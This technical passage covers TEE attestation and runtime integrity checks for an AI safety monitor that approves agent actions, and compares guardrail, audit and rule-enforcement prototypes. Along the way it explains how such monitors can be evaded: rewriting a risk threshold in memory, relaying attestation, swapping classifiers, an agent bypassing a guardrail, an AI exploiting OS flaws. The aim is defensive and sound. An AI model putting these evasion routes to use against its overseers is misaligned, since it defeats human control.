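The remedy that Sardar recommends is post-handshake attestation, with a value in the report that depends on the finished connection. TLS has a function called an exporter that lets both ends derive such a value, $\mathit{ekm}$, from the connection's secrets. The monitor can put this in the report data:

$b = H(\text{label}, n, \mathit{ekm}, pk_M)$

Including $pk_M$ also ties the monitor's signed verdicts to the same report. If an impostor sits between the gateway and the monitor, each side has a different connection, so the exporter value in the monitor's report doesn't match the gateway's. An impostor who steals the server's TLS private key still fails this check, provided the monitor only attests values from its own connections. The gateway must also hold back the agent's actions until the check succeeds.

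An honest proxy that decrypts the traffic would fail this check too. The operator must either let the TLS connection run all the way to the TEE or set up a second encrypted connection inside the TLS connection.

Sardar knows of no attacks on post-handshake attestation, but work on a formal proof was still under way in July 2026. The absence of known attacks is fairly weak evidence that the method is secure. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar favoured *intra*-handshake attestation for its security and low latency, and described post-handshake attestation as slow. The delay hardly matters for a gateway that keeps one connection open for many actions, because the extra exchange of messages happens only at the start.

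### Checking the server and the machine as well

An exporter value can't protect the gateway from someone with a stolen attestation key, who can sign a report with the correct value for their own connection. The gateway therefore needs ordinary server authentication too, so that the attacker must also steal the private key for the monitor's certificate. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, point out that several designs use one long-lived key for both purposes, so stealing that key defeats both checks.

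Server authentication does little against a dishonest operator, who may well control the certificate. A list of accepted chips would still rule out keys stolen from other machines, but Sardar and colleagues report that members of the IETF asked how the client would find out which chip identifiers are legitimate. If the operator supplies the list, they could include a chip they have already broken into.

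Reports about different parts of a system can also come from different machines. Sasaki and colleagues address this problem when one program calls a TEE and a separate program measures the caller. Both sides use a key that their TEEs can derive only on the same machine, and the called TEE rejects measurements that arrive without it.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) proposes checking each TEE, giving it a secret only if it passes, and then using the secret to authenticate connections. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product based on this approach, and claims that the approach makes the attack inapplicable. But if the secret's owner sends it over a connection that isn't tied to the report, an impostor could receive it. Encrypting the secret with a public key from the report data would prevent that, as long as the matching private key stays inside the TEE. Anyone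 who later steals the secret can also impersonate the monitor.

### TLSLatch

Changing the TLS software in every product would take a lot of work. Gu and colleagues designed TLSLatch to add attestation to existing programs without changing their code, certificates or TLS libraries. It ties the report to the server's key share for the current connection:

$b = H(\text{server}, \mathit{group}, g^y)$

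Here $\mathit{group}$ identifies the mathematical group the two sides use. A program inside the confidential virtual machine watches the handshake and requests a report only for a key share that an active local connection has sent. Another program, on the client's machine, lets the opening message through but holds back all later traffic. This second program computes $b$ from the key share the client received and releases the traffic only if the report matches.

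If an impostor with a stolen certificate key sends a different key share, it won't match the report. If the impostor forwards the monitor's $g^y$, the check passes, but the impostor can't decrypt the traffic that follows because it doesn't know $y$.

This design doesn't meet Sardar and colleagues' demand for a shared secret in the report, since $g^y$ is public. Gu and colleagues rely on the approved software to keep $y$ inside the TEE. They acknowledge that their proof fails if an attacker copies $y$ or controls a TEE that the client would accept. A stolen $y$ is less useful than a stolen long-lived key because the server generates a new $y$ for each connection. The proof also doesn't cover connections that resume an earlier session or send data before the handshake finishes.

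The researchers tested TLSLatch on a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese chip with its own type of confidential virtual machine:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time added to a 1 KB request on a new connection | 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds |
| Time added to a 64 MB transfer | 0.4% to 4.6% |
| Average time to generate a report | 3.37 milliseconds |
| Throughput with 64 simultaneous requests | 271 requests a second |

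The server handled only 271 requests a second because each new connection needs its own report. A gateway that took ten actions a second and opened a new connection for each would stay far below that limit, and the delay would take up at most about 6% of the 100 milliseconds available per action. Timings on AMD or Intel hardware may differ.

A batch mode covers many connections with one report and reached 2,894 requests a second, 94% of the speed of ordinary TLS. However, it sends data before confirming the connections, and the oldest connection in each batch waits an average of about 4.5 seconds for confirmation. At ten actions a second, the gateway could execute about 45 actions before detecting a problem, so this mode is a poor choice for approving actions.

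### The SEAT working group

The IETF is trying to standardize attested TLS through its Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group. The Internet Society's *New Working Groups* dates the group from 9 October 2025. Its charter, in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, includes several of the lessons above. The protocol must keep TLS server authentication alongside attestation, tie the report to the connection and allow fresh evidence for each connection. It may add extensions to TLS but may not change existing TLS messages or how TLS derives keys. The charter also calls for formal analysis while the group writes the specification.

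By late September 2026, the IETF listed only one document as formally adopted by the group, a description of use cases. Two competing protocol proposals remained individual drafts. One attests during the handshake and adds later checks on the same connection, and the other attests only after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues argue that the first proposal's later checks may prevent relay attacks, but that its handshake check then adds complexity for no clear benefit. Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* presents the post-handshake draft as the speaker's own proposal, so Sardar has a stake in the outcome.

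## Keeping the check valid after launch

An attestation report describes the monitor at one moment, but the gateway relies on it until the next check. If the gateway checks a report every ten minutes and executes ten actions a second, it receives 6,000 verdicts between checks. An intruder who takes over the monitor just after a check could forge nearly all of them.

Checking once a minute would cut that to 600, but only if the next report could reveal the intruder. AMD's SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine's memory when it starts and repeats that measurement in every later report. Suppose an intruder exploits a bug in the monitor and overwrites the instruction that compares the risk score with the threshold, so that every action passes. If the gateway requests another report a second later, the chip signs the new nonce together with the measurement taken before the attack, and every check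 succeeds.

Intel's TDX can also report measurements made after launch, which are kept in registers that software extends as it loads files. Umbra, whose software checks TDX reports on the user's own device, documents a layout with four of these registers alongside the launch measurement. But an intruder who writes directly into memory doesn't have to extend the registers, so they may not show the change.

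Repeating a launch report still shows whether the chip's firmware is recent enough and whether the operator has restarted the machine with different software. To find altered memory, though, a program has to examine the memory again.

### What a program can measure while the monitor runs

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash each program and library as it loads. This exposes an intruder who downloads a new program and starts it. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, point out that IMA works best on compiled programs and may miss Python code that a script loads or generates while it runs. This matters for an AI monitor because many language-model classifiers run on Python.

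Other checks cover the kernel, because an intruder who controls it can hide from every program that runs on it. One method that takes little computation is to hash the table that directs each system call to its kernel function and compare the result with the hash from startup. This misses an intruder who redirects a function with the kernel's own debugging features, because the table stays the same. Spina and colleagues want products either to list these redirections or to disclose that they don't check for them.

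*Control-flow attestation* records the order in which a program executes its instructions. Tigist Abera and colleagues proposed a version called C-FLAT in 2016 for small embedded devices. Each time the program enters a new block of instructions $b_i$, a protected component updates a running hash:

$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, b_i)$

The verifier compares the final value with the values that legitimate runs produce. This can reveal return-oriented programming, which a hash of the code misses because the attack doesn't change the code. The method works poorly for a language model because the model's arithmetic takes almost the same path whatever the weights are.

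| What the check examines | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files as they load | A new program or library | Code written straight into memory | One hash per file |
| Kernel tables and module list | Redirected system calls, unapproved kernel modules | Redirections through debugging features | A few small hashes at each check |
| Kernel data structures | Rootkits that hide processes | A change that the intruder reverses before the check | Reading up to gigabytes of memory |
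| Control flow | Legitimate code executed in the wrong order | Changed data on a permitted path | Extra work at every branch |
| New processes and network connections | An unexpected command line or upload | Misuse that resembles normal activity | Constant monitoring |

None of these checks would reliably detect an intruder who changes the monitor's threshold in memory from 0.5 to 0.99. No new file loads, the kernel stays intact, and the program follows a legitimate path to "allow". Spina and colleagues exclude such data-only attacks from the scope of their framework.

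Periodic checks can also miss a short intrusion. If a check comes at an unpredictable moment once every $T$ seconds and the change lasts $w$ seconds, the chance of catching it is about $w/T$. With one check a minute, the chance of catching a five-second change is about 8%, and 50 actions can pass in the meantime. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid the checks.

### MITRE's draft framework

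Spina and colleagues come from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. Their public draft of May 2026 sorts the evidence into three layers:

- *Platform*: is this a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware?
- *Image*: is the loaded software what the owner approved?
- *Runtime*: has anyone tampered with the system since, and is the software behaving as expected?

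The draft recommends collecting runtime evidence every 60 seconds. A program called the appraiser compares the evidence with the reference values and signs a result. The platform and image layers can only pass or fail, but the runtime layer can also return an alert, which lets the operator learn what normal behaviour looks like before enforcing it. If any layer fails, the key service stops releasing the keys the software needs. The draft then recommends replacing the whole machine instead of repairing it.

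The appraiser runs inside the TEE or right next to it, because a kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory, too much to send elsewhere every minute. But the draft lets the appraiser run in a container beside the monitor's, where both share a kernel, so an intruder who controls that kernel could feed the appraiser false data. AMD's hardware can run the appraiser at a higher privilege level than the kernel, and the gateway's owner should insist on this or a similar protection.

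An intruder might block the results instead of falsifying them. The draft's rule is to withdraw trust when no result arrives for twice the checking interval, which is two minutes at the default setting, or 1,200 actions. The gateway could stop after a shorter silence. The draft also lets it request an immediate check before an especially dangerous action.

For AI workloads, the draft adds controls to the same three layers. The image layer covers system prompts, filter rules and a signed list of the outside sources from which a model may retrieve documents. For model weights, Spina and colleagues avoid hashing at startup and rely on authenticated encryption, under which decryption fails if someone without the key has changed the file. They call this equivalent to hashing, but an operator who has the key can encrypt a cheaper model, and it will decrypt without error. They also say the system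 should record a digest. Comparing that digest with the auditor's value would reveal the substitution, provided the digest comes from a function like SHA-256.

The draft offers little help with checking the weights once they are in a GPU's memory, because GPU makers have not standardized the data needed to do so. It also gives no figures for how much the runtime checks slow a machine down.

A simpler precaution is to restart the monitor every few hours, which removes any change that exists only in memory. Reay's 2018 proposal gave each Monitor a fixed lifetime, which would have the same effect. Since hashing 140 GB of weights takes more than a minute, the operator needs a second copy of the monitor to take over during the restart. Restarting doesn't fix the bug that let the intruder in, so the intruder may be able to return.

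### Replacing an approved version

Because any update changes the monitor's digest, the gateway needs advance notice of a legitimate one:

1. The developer builds the new version, and the auditor reproduces the build.
2. The auditor reviews the changes and tests the result.
3. The auditor publishes the new digest in a transparency log and signs a new list of accepted digests.
4. For a set period, such as 24 hours, the gateway accepts both versions while the operator starts the new one and moves the traffic to it.
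5. The auditor removes the old digest from the list, and the gateway closes any remaining connections to the old version.

If the gateway checks reports only when it connects, removing a digest from the list doesn't affect a connection that is already open. TLS also lets a client resume an earlier session without a new report. Spina and colleagues suggest disabling this feature, or limiting it to sessions no older than the checking interval.

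While the gateway accepts both versions, the operator decides which one to run, so the gateway is only as safe as the weaker version. This risk is acceptable when the update corrects a spelling mistake. If the old version has a flaw that lets an agent bypass the monitor, the owner should withdraw that version immediately, even if the gateway has to stop until the new one is running.

Most updates won't change the 140 GB of weights. *Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) proposes arranging the digests of all components in a Merkle tree, so that an update requires new evidence only for the part that changed. The design is theoretical, and the paper reports no measurements. One variant sorts the digests so that component order doesn't matter, which could be dangerous for a monitor. If the operator swapped the contents of the lists of allowed and blocked websites, the tree's root hash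 would stay the same. Hashing each file's name together with its contents prevents this.

The gateway's own verifier needs updates too. In August 2026, Intel announced a fix for its library for checking TDX reports because the library could leave out details that customers need to verify a platform (Intel, 2026). A verification service can also shut down. Intel planned to end one of its attestation services for SGX, its older enclave technology, on 2 April 2025 and told users to move to an alternative.

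### Rollback to an old version

An operator can also reinstall an older monitor that the auditor once approved. Its signature is still valid, but it has a flaw that a later version fixed. Removing the old digest from the accepted list prevents this *rollback attack* only if the gateway has the latest list. An attacker who controls the network can deliver last month's list, which also has a valid signature. The auditor should number the lists, and the gateway should remember the highest number it has seen and reject anything lower. Each list also needs an expiry date, or the attacker could hold back the new ones.

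The monitor's data needs the same protection. If the monitor accepts any list of malicious websites that the maintainer has signed, the operator can supply one from last year. Saving the latest version number on the monitor's disk doesn't help, because the operator can restore the whole disk from a backup, including the old number. The monitor can instead track the version with a hardware counter that only goes up, or the gateway can store the number.

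A strict version counter makes it harder to undo a bad update. If the new monitor blocks legitimate work, the developer has to release the old code again under a higher version number.

Firmware also needs a minimum version. A report lists separate versions for several firmware components, and the verifier requires

$v_i \geq m_i \quad \text{for every component } i$

where $v_i$ is the installed version and $m_i$ is the minimum. Each component has to pass individually, because new microcode can't make up for a flawed bootloader. After finding a flaw, Intel issues new signed components, and Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that everyone involved has to install them before relying parties can check for them through attestation. The gateway's owner must then decide how soon to raise the minimum. Doing so on the first day stops the gateway until the operator has installed the update,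 but waiting a month leaves a publicly known flaw open for a month.

### Rotating and revoking keys

*Rotation* replaces a key on a schedule, so a thief who copied it unnoticed can't use it for long. A monitor that generates its key at launch gets a new one every time it restarts, and the gateway must check a new report before accepting that key. Spina and colleagues recommend that no trust carry over from before a restart, and suggest that credentials based on attestation last no longer than two or three checking intervals.

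*Revocation* cancels a key before it expires, usually because someone may have stolen it. Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates for its chips' attestation keys. An attacker can block the download of a new list, so the gateway should stop accepting reports once its copy of the list has expired.

Revoking a signing key also casts doubt on archived verdicts. Suppose investigators discover on 10 June that an intruder has copied the monitor's key, and they can show that the key was safe until the end of 3 June. The dates inside the verdicts can't show when they were signed, because the thief can sign any date. But if the gateway sent the verdicts to a transparency log as they arrived, the log's timestamps show which ones existed by the end of 3 June, and an auditor can still rely on those. About six million verdicts from the following week need other evidence, as does any verdict missing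 from the log, whatever its date.

The gateway can build a Merkle tree from each minute's 600 verdicts and log only the root, which takes 1,440 entries a day instead of the 864,000 needed to log every verdict separately. The proof that a verdict is in the tree is 10 digests, or 320 bytes. Neither the operator nor the gateway's owner should run the log, since either might want to backdate an entry. The archive must also include the old public keys and attestation reports, or nobody can check later which program signed a verdict.

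### Why quantum computers threaten signatures more than hashes

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large public number $n$ into its two prime factors. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this efficiently by finding how often a sequence repeats. For $n = 15$, the powers of 2 leave these remainders after division by 15:

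$2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, \ldots$

The sequence repeats every $r = 4$ steps. The numbers on either side of $2^{r/2} = 4$ are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a real RSA key, $r$ is far too large for an ordinary computer to find. A related method recovers the private key from an elliptic-curve public key, so Ed25519 and ECDSA, another common signature scheme, would also fail. Longer keys would help little, because the attacker's work grows only modestly with key length.

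Hash functions have no known repeating pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces the search for a SHA-256 preimage from about $2^{256}$ steps to $2^{128}$. It also gains little from extra machines, since a hundred of them finish only ten times sooner. *Q-Day survival guide* (Savage, 2026) reports that most cryptographers, including those at the US standards agency NIST, see no imminent threat. The stricter US rules for national security systems, CNSA 2.0, require SHA-384 or SHA-512. Published digests and Merkle trees can therefore stay much as they are, but the signatures on them need replacing.

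NIST published two replacement signature standards in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both produce much larger signatures than Ed25519:

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signed verdicts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 125 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2.2 GB |
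| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 2.9 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 4.1 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 6.9 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 | 17,088 | 14.8 GB |

ML-DSA is the practical choice for signing verdicts. SLH-DSA-128s signs so slowly that it could use up the tenth of a second available for each action, but it would suit an auditor's monthly list of digests. ML-DSA's larger public keys are not a problem for attestation, because the report data holds only a digest of the key.

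NIST has also approved LMS and XMSS, two hash-based signature schemes used mainly for firmware. With either scheme, the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. Restoring a signing machine from a backup could make it reuse a key, which could let an attacker forge signatures.

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, but can't forge a signature until a quantum computer can break the signature scheme. Until then, a verdict that expires within seconds is safe. Archived verdicts need longer protection because an attacker could eventually forge verdicts with old dates. Checking the archive against the log can expose these forgeries too, provided someone signs the log's latest root with a quantum-resistant key before such a computer exists.

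Savage, an engineer at Red Hat, says most estimates now put this moment at or before 2030. The hardware results in the same talk are less conclusive. A March 2026 estimate suggests that 26,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in a few days. The largest array so far has 6,100 qubits, and that type of machine can't yet perform all the operations Shor's method needs.

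### Migration dates and hardware support

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on the post-quantum migration. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* identifies it as Executive Order 14409. According to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, federal agencies must switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by 31 December 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by 31 December 2031. The order excludes national security systems, which follow CNSA 2.0. Savage notes that under CNSA 2.0, all new software purchases must comply from 1 January 2027, and agencies must by the end of 2030 phase out equipment that can't support the new algorithms.

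Attestation hardware is behind this schedule. Savage reports that AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX sign their reports with ECDSA. The latest TPM specification includes ML-DSA, but as of June 2026 its reference code was unfinished and manufacturers had not yet built the chips. Savage found no public timetable from AMD for its root of trust or from NVIDIA for confidential computing.

Intel has announced quantum-resistant cryptography and improved attestation for TDX, but no availability dates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel's *Securing the Future* promises full compliance on all new platforms by 2030, while Savage cites an Intel keynote that gave 2029. Intel has offered quantum-resistant checks on its processors' microcode since 2023, but these protect updates going into the chip, not the reports it signs.

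The monitor's developer can switch to signing verdicts with ML-DSA without waiting for new chips, since software inside the TEE chooses that algorithm. Spina and colleagues already require a quantum-resistant scheme for the results their framework publishes. But the report that ties the new key to the approved code would still have an ECDSA signature. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge a report for their own ML-DSA key, and the gateway would accept their verdicts. Savage expects that owners will have to replace any current hardware that can't get the new signatures through a software or firmware update within two to four years.

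## Three designs that attest AI safety checks

Researchers have already combined these techniques in AI safety prototypes. One shows a chatbot's user that a guardrail examined an answer, and another shows that a model took a particular safety test. A third, which has no remote user, stops a machine from loading unapproved control software or rules.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A *guardrail* is a program that checks what an AI agent receives, does or answers, much like the monitor in the running example. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Xisen Jin and colleagues let users confirm that a publicly known guardrail ran, without making the developer reveal the agent. Both run in an Amazon Nitro enclave:

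1. The developer puts the guardrail into a wrapper program and starts it in the enclave. Amazon's hypervisor records the wrapper's measurement, $m$.
2. The developer loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, because it arrives later.
3. A user sends a message $x$. The wrapper passes it to the agent, applies the guardrail and returns the response $r$.
4. The wrapper computes $d = H(x, r)$ and requests an attestation report containing $m$ and $d$.
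5. The user checks Amazon's signature, compares $m$ with the measurement of the published wrapper, and recomputes $d$ from the message and the response.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its language model. OpenClaw could reach a model only through a relay inside the enclave, so the relay could apply the guardrail to every input, tool call and output.

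They then simulated three kinds of tampering. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong measurement in 10 of 10 attempts. Changing a random byte of the report made the signature invalid in 100 of 100 attempts, and changing the response produced the wrong digest in 100 of 100. A working hash and signature should produce these results. They show the prototype performs its checks correctly, but the tests did not include attempts to fool the guardrail or break into the enclave.

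A demonstration on the messaging service Telegram was less strict, because its reports included the response but not the user's message. A developer could get a report for "Yes, that's safe" in reply to a harmless question and then present it as the reply to a dangerous one. A signed "allow" that didn't include the digest of the action would have the same flaw.

The private agent is another weak point. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands in the enclave could bypass the guardrail. The measurement would stay the same because the agent isn't part of it. They suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

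The enclave also slowed everything down:

| Step | In the enclave | Outside it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard safety check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to a ToxicChat message | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Response to a factual question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |
| Generating a report | 98 ms | – | – |
| Checking a report | 5 ms | – | – |

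The researchers report an average overhead of 34%, but the four percentages in their table average about 30%. The 34% figure matches the average of the first two rows. These percentages are rough because the times varied a great deal. For example, the Llama Guard check took an average of 421 milliseconds outside the enclave, with a standard deviation of 247 milliseconds.

Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot won't notice another 98 milliseconds. In the running example, though, each action has only a tenth of a second, and a new report for every verdict would take almost all of it. This is another reason to check a report only once per connection.

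The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could run OpenClaw without an enclave. Most of the difference comes from memory, since the enclave has to hold a small operating system as well as the guardrail. The monthly cost is about $138 instead of $7.50, which a business could easily afford.

The measurement also left out an important part of the safety check, the weights of Llama Guard 3, a classifier with eight billion parameters. It covered the code that called the classifier, but the researchers made that call through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenRouter or the company hosting the model could have substituted a weaker classifier without changing $m$. The researchers leave it to users to decide whether to trust such services.

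Even the genuine classifier made many mistakes. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages from chatbot users, it missed 46% of the unsafe examples (a recall of 0.54), and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe (a precision of 0.59). Loki, the fact checker, caught 81% of the false claims in its test. A report is just as valid when the guardrail is wrong, and the researchers warn against advertising one as proof of safety.

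### Proving that a model was tested

A user may also want to know how the model itself performed in a safety test. A model's provider usually won't hand over the weights, and an auditor won't reveal the test questions because the provider could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both parties send their secrets to an enclave that neither controls. (This is a different system from the similarly named logging service, Attestable Audit.)

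The enclave first generates a key pair and publishes a report containing the public key. Each party checks this report and then encrypts its files for the enclave. Three protocols use this arrangement:

- *Prepare* makes a smaller version of the model. The enclave decrypts the full model $M$ and *quantizes* it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. It then hashes both versions and returns the smaller one, $M_q$, to the provider in encrypted form.
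- *Audit* tests the model. The enclave runs the auditor's code and questions against $M_q$ in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurements. It publishes only the overall result, $R$.
- *Inference* answers users. The enclave downloads the earlier reports, checks that the provider has loaded the model they describe, and shuts down if the hashes don't match. It then decrypts the user's prompt $p$ and returns the response $x$ with a new report.

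Each report also contains the measurement of the enclave's own software:

| Protocol | What the report ties together | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | $H(M)$ and $H(M_q)$ | The smaller model came from the full one |
| Audit | $H(M_q)$, the hash of the test code and questions, and $R$ | This model got this result on this test |
| Inference | $H(M)$, $p$, $x$ and $R$ | The model with that result gave this response |

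A user who gets a harmful response can show the last report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Unlike this description, the published pseudocode for the audit puts only the two hashes in the report, and the enclave publishes the result $R$ separately. Anyone who followed the pseudocode literally would leave $R$ unsigned, and a dishonest provider could publish a better score beside a genuine report. This is probably a mistake in the pseudocode, since the paper's text says the report includes the result. Schnabl and colleagues also say they left out protection against replayed messages, which a real system would need.

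Testing $M_q$ and then deploying $M$ creates another gap, because the reports show that one model came from the other but not that they behave alike. The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, quantized to four bits per weight. In the enclave, it answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A 16-bit version on a GPU scored 58.9%. The shares of toxic responses were closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%, a difference of one response in 500. A safety test could easily miss a change in rare behaviour.

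The prototype was also slow and expensive:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Eight cores without an enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

(A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

Running the model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. They report a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU ($0.12) with four ordinary cores outside an enclave ($2.61).

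Very little of this comes from attestation. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary machine. It cost more than twice as much per token, mainly because it needed a larger machine with half its cores outside the enclave. The rest of the difference comes from running a language model on a CPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, even a one-token verdict would take more than half a second, which is far too slow for checking ten actions a second. The researchers expected an overhead of about five times on confidential GPUs, but later measurements suggest it would be lower.

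### What confidential GPUs cost

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter model running with and without confidential mode on an NVIDIA H100 rented from Microsoft. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests two models on an H100 in Google's cloud. The best source for the newer B200 is *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), although Asad and Grunseid both work for a company called Confidential.ai. NVIDIA's own figures, given earlier, are for its B300.

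| Source | GPU | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4% to 8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | 15% and 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30% to 40% |
| NVIDIA (the vendor's own tests) | B300 | 1% to 7.5% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith report the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the confidential machine's throughput. Measured against the ordinary machine's throughput, the losses are about 15% and 17%. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token in confidential mode. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

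Software explains much of the variation on the B200. A CPU sends the GPU its work as a series of small jobs, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each. Their test program needed 181 jobs for each step of generating text, and each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When they combined the jobs into a single submission, confidential mode made each step take only 4% longer. NVIDIA's results also come from software with fixes for confidential mode, so an operator who installs the standard version may see a much larger slowdown.

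A monitor may also lose more performance than a chatbot. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the H200, like the H100, loses the most performance with short inputs and small batches, and less as inputs and batches grow. The monitor in the running example judges short actions one at a time because the gateway can't wait for a large batch. Anyone planning such a system should test it with real actions instead of relying on a chatbot benchmark.

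Even so, confidential mode adds far less to the cost than the 48-fold increase in the enclave prototype. Suppose the monitor processes 1,000 tokens for each action, or 864 million a day. At the prototype's prices for its 8-billion-parameter model, this would cost about $50,000 a day in the enclave and $1,040 on the ordinary GPU, an L40S. Adding 20% for confidential mode would raise the GPU cost to about $1,240, although the L40S has no such mode and GPUs that do are usually more expensive to rent.

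CPUs needn't be as expensive as they were in the prototype, either. Chrapek and colleagues used recent Intel processors with circuits built for the matrix arithmetic in language models. For short inputs processed a few at a time, confidential H100 GPUs cost up to twice as much per token as these CPUs. The difference disappeared with larger batches or longer inputs. A confidential CPU might therefore be a reasonable choice for a small monitor that reads brief commands.

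GPUs also make more ambitious audits possible. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests to training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and chat sessions on an H100 paired with an Intel TDX processor. The evidence covers both processors, and the overhead was below 11% for common operations. The system was designed to have a small overhead compared with ordinary confidential computing, so some of that overhead may come on top of the losses in the table.

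### Refusing unsigned control software

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the threat from the AI itself than on a dishonest operator. It considers an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions that controls a car or another dangerous machine. Every command the AI sends must go through a *rule enforcement module*, a deterministic program on a separate device. The module passes the command on, changes it to comply with the rules, or replaces it with an instruction to do nothing. If the AI asks for a sharp turn at high speed, for example, the module can reduce the steering angle. In the running example, the module would do the jobs of both monitor and gateway, using fixed rules instead of a classifier.

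The device checks signatures before loading anything important. Secure boot, anchored by a TPM (the security chip introduced earlier), checks the bootloader and then the operating system. The platform then checks the module's signature, and the module uses a built-in public key to check the signature on its rules. For updates, it also checks the version number. The people who sign the module and the rules use separate offline computers and keep their private keys on USB devices that never release them. The rules can also require signatures from several people.

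As with secure boot in general, all of this happens inside the device, so nobody elsewhere can tell whether the checks took place.

The paper includes a formal proof that the AI can't get an unacceptable command executed. Let $m$ be the program the platform loaded, $r$ the rules it loaded, and $q$ the approved rules. Leaving out the keys, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The platform loads $m$ only if $\mathrm{verify}(\mathrm{sign}(H(\mathrm{REM}))) = H(m)$, where $\mathrm{REM}$ is the approved module.
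2. Verification undoes signing, so $H(\mathrm{REM}) = H(m)$.
3. Different files never have the same hash, so $m = \mathrm{REM}$.
4. The same reasoning applied to the rules gives $r = q$.
5. By assumption, the approved module and rules turn every command $c$ in every state $s$ into an acceptable one.

It follows that

$\forall c, s: \ m(c, r, s) \in \mathrm{Acceptable}(s)$

The third step isn't literally true. SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible digests and there are infinitely many possible files, so some files must share a digest, which is called a collision. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge ignoring a tiny probability. A more careful proof would limit the attacker's computing power and calculate the chance of finding a collision. The correction makes no practical difference for SHA-256, but it means "unlimited intelligence" can't include unlimited computing power.

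The second step describes textbook RSA, where checking a signature recovers the signed hash. The paper also mentions Ed25519, where checking a signature only shows whether it is valid. Rewording the step would fix the mismatch.

The first step is a more serious problem because it assumes that the platform performs the check. The researchers list a compromised platform among the possible attacks and reply that the platform can protect itself, provided nobody attacks the hardware. They assume this without proving it. Their prototype also runs on Linux. Thorough testing and formal verification may be realistic for a small module, but not for all of Linux. If the AI found a flaw in the operating system after startup, it might take control of the device while every signature remained valid.

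The fifth step assumes that people have written good enough rules and that the module applies them correctly. Given those assumptions, the cryptography only has to show that the device loaded the right two files. The proof therefore covers much less than a claim of provable safety "under extreme threat models" suggests.

The experiments are small. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak language model from OpenAI, had to find paths through mazes. The researchers tested it on ten random mazes of each size, ten times each:

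| Maze | Model alone | Model with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The module rejected every step into a blocked square and let the model try again. Complete rules are easy to write for a maze, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of governing a real car, which is writing such rules. In other tests, the device did not run an altered module or open altered rules, and it blocked another program from reaching the controls.

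### Who checks whom

The three designs protect different people from different kinds of cheating:

| | Proof-of-Guardrail | Attestable Audits | Governable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
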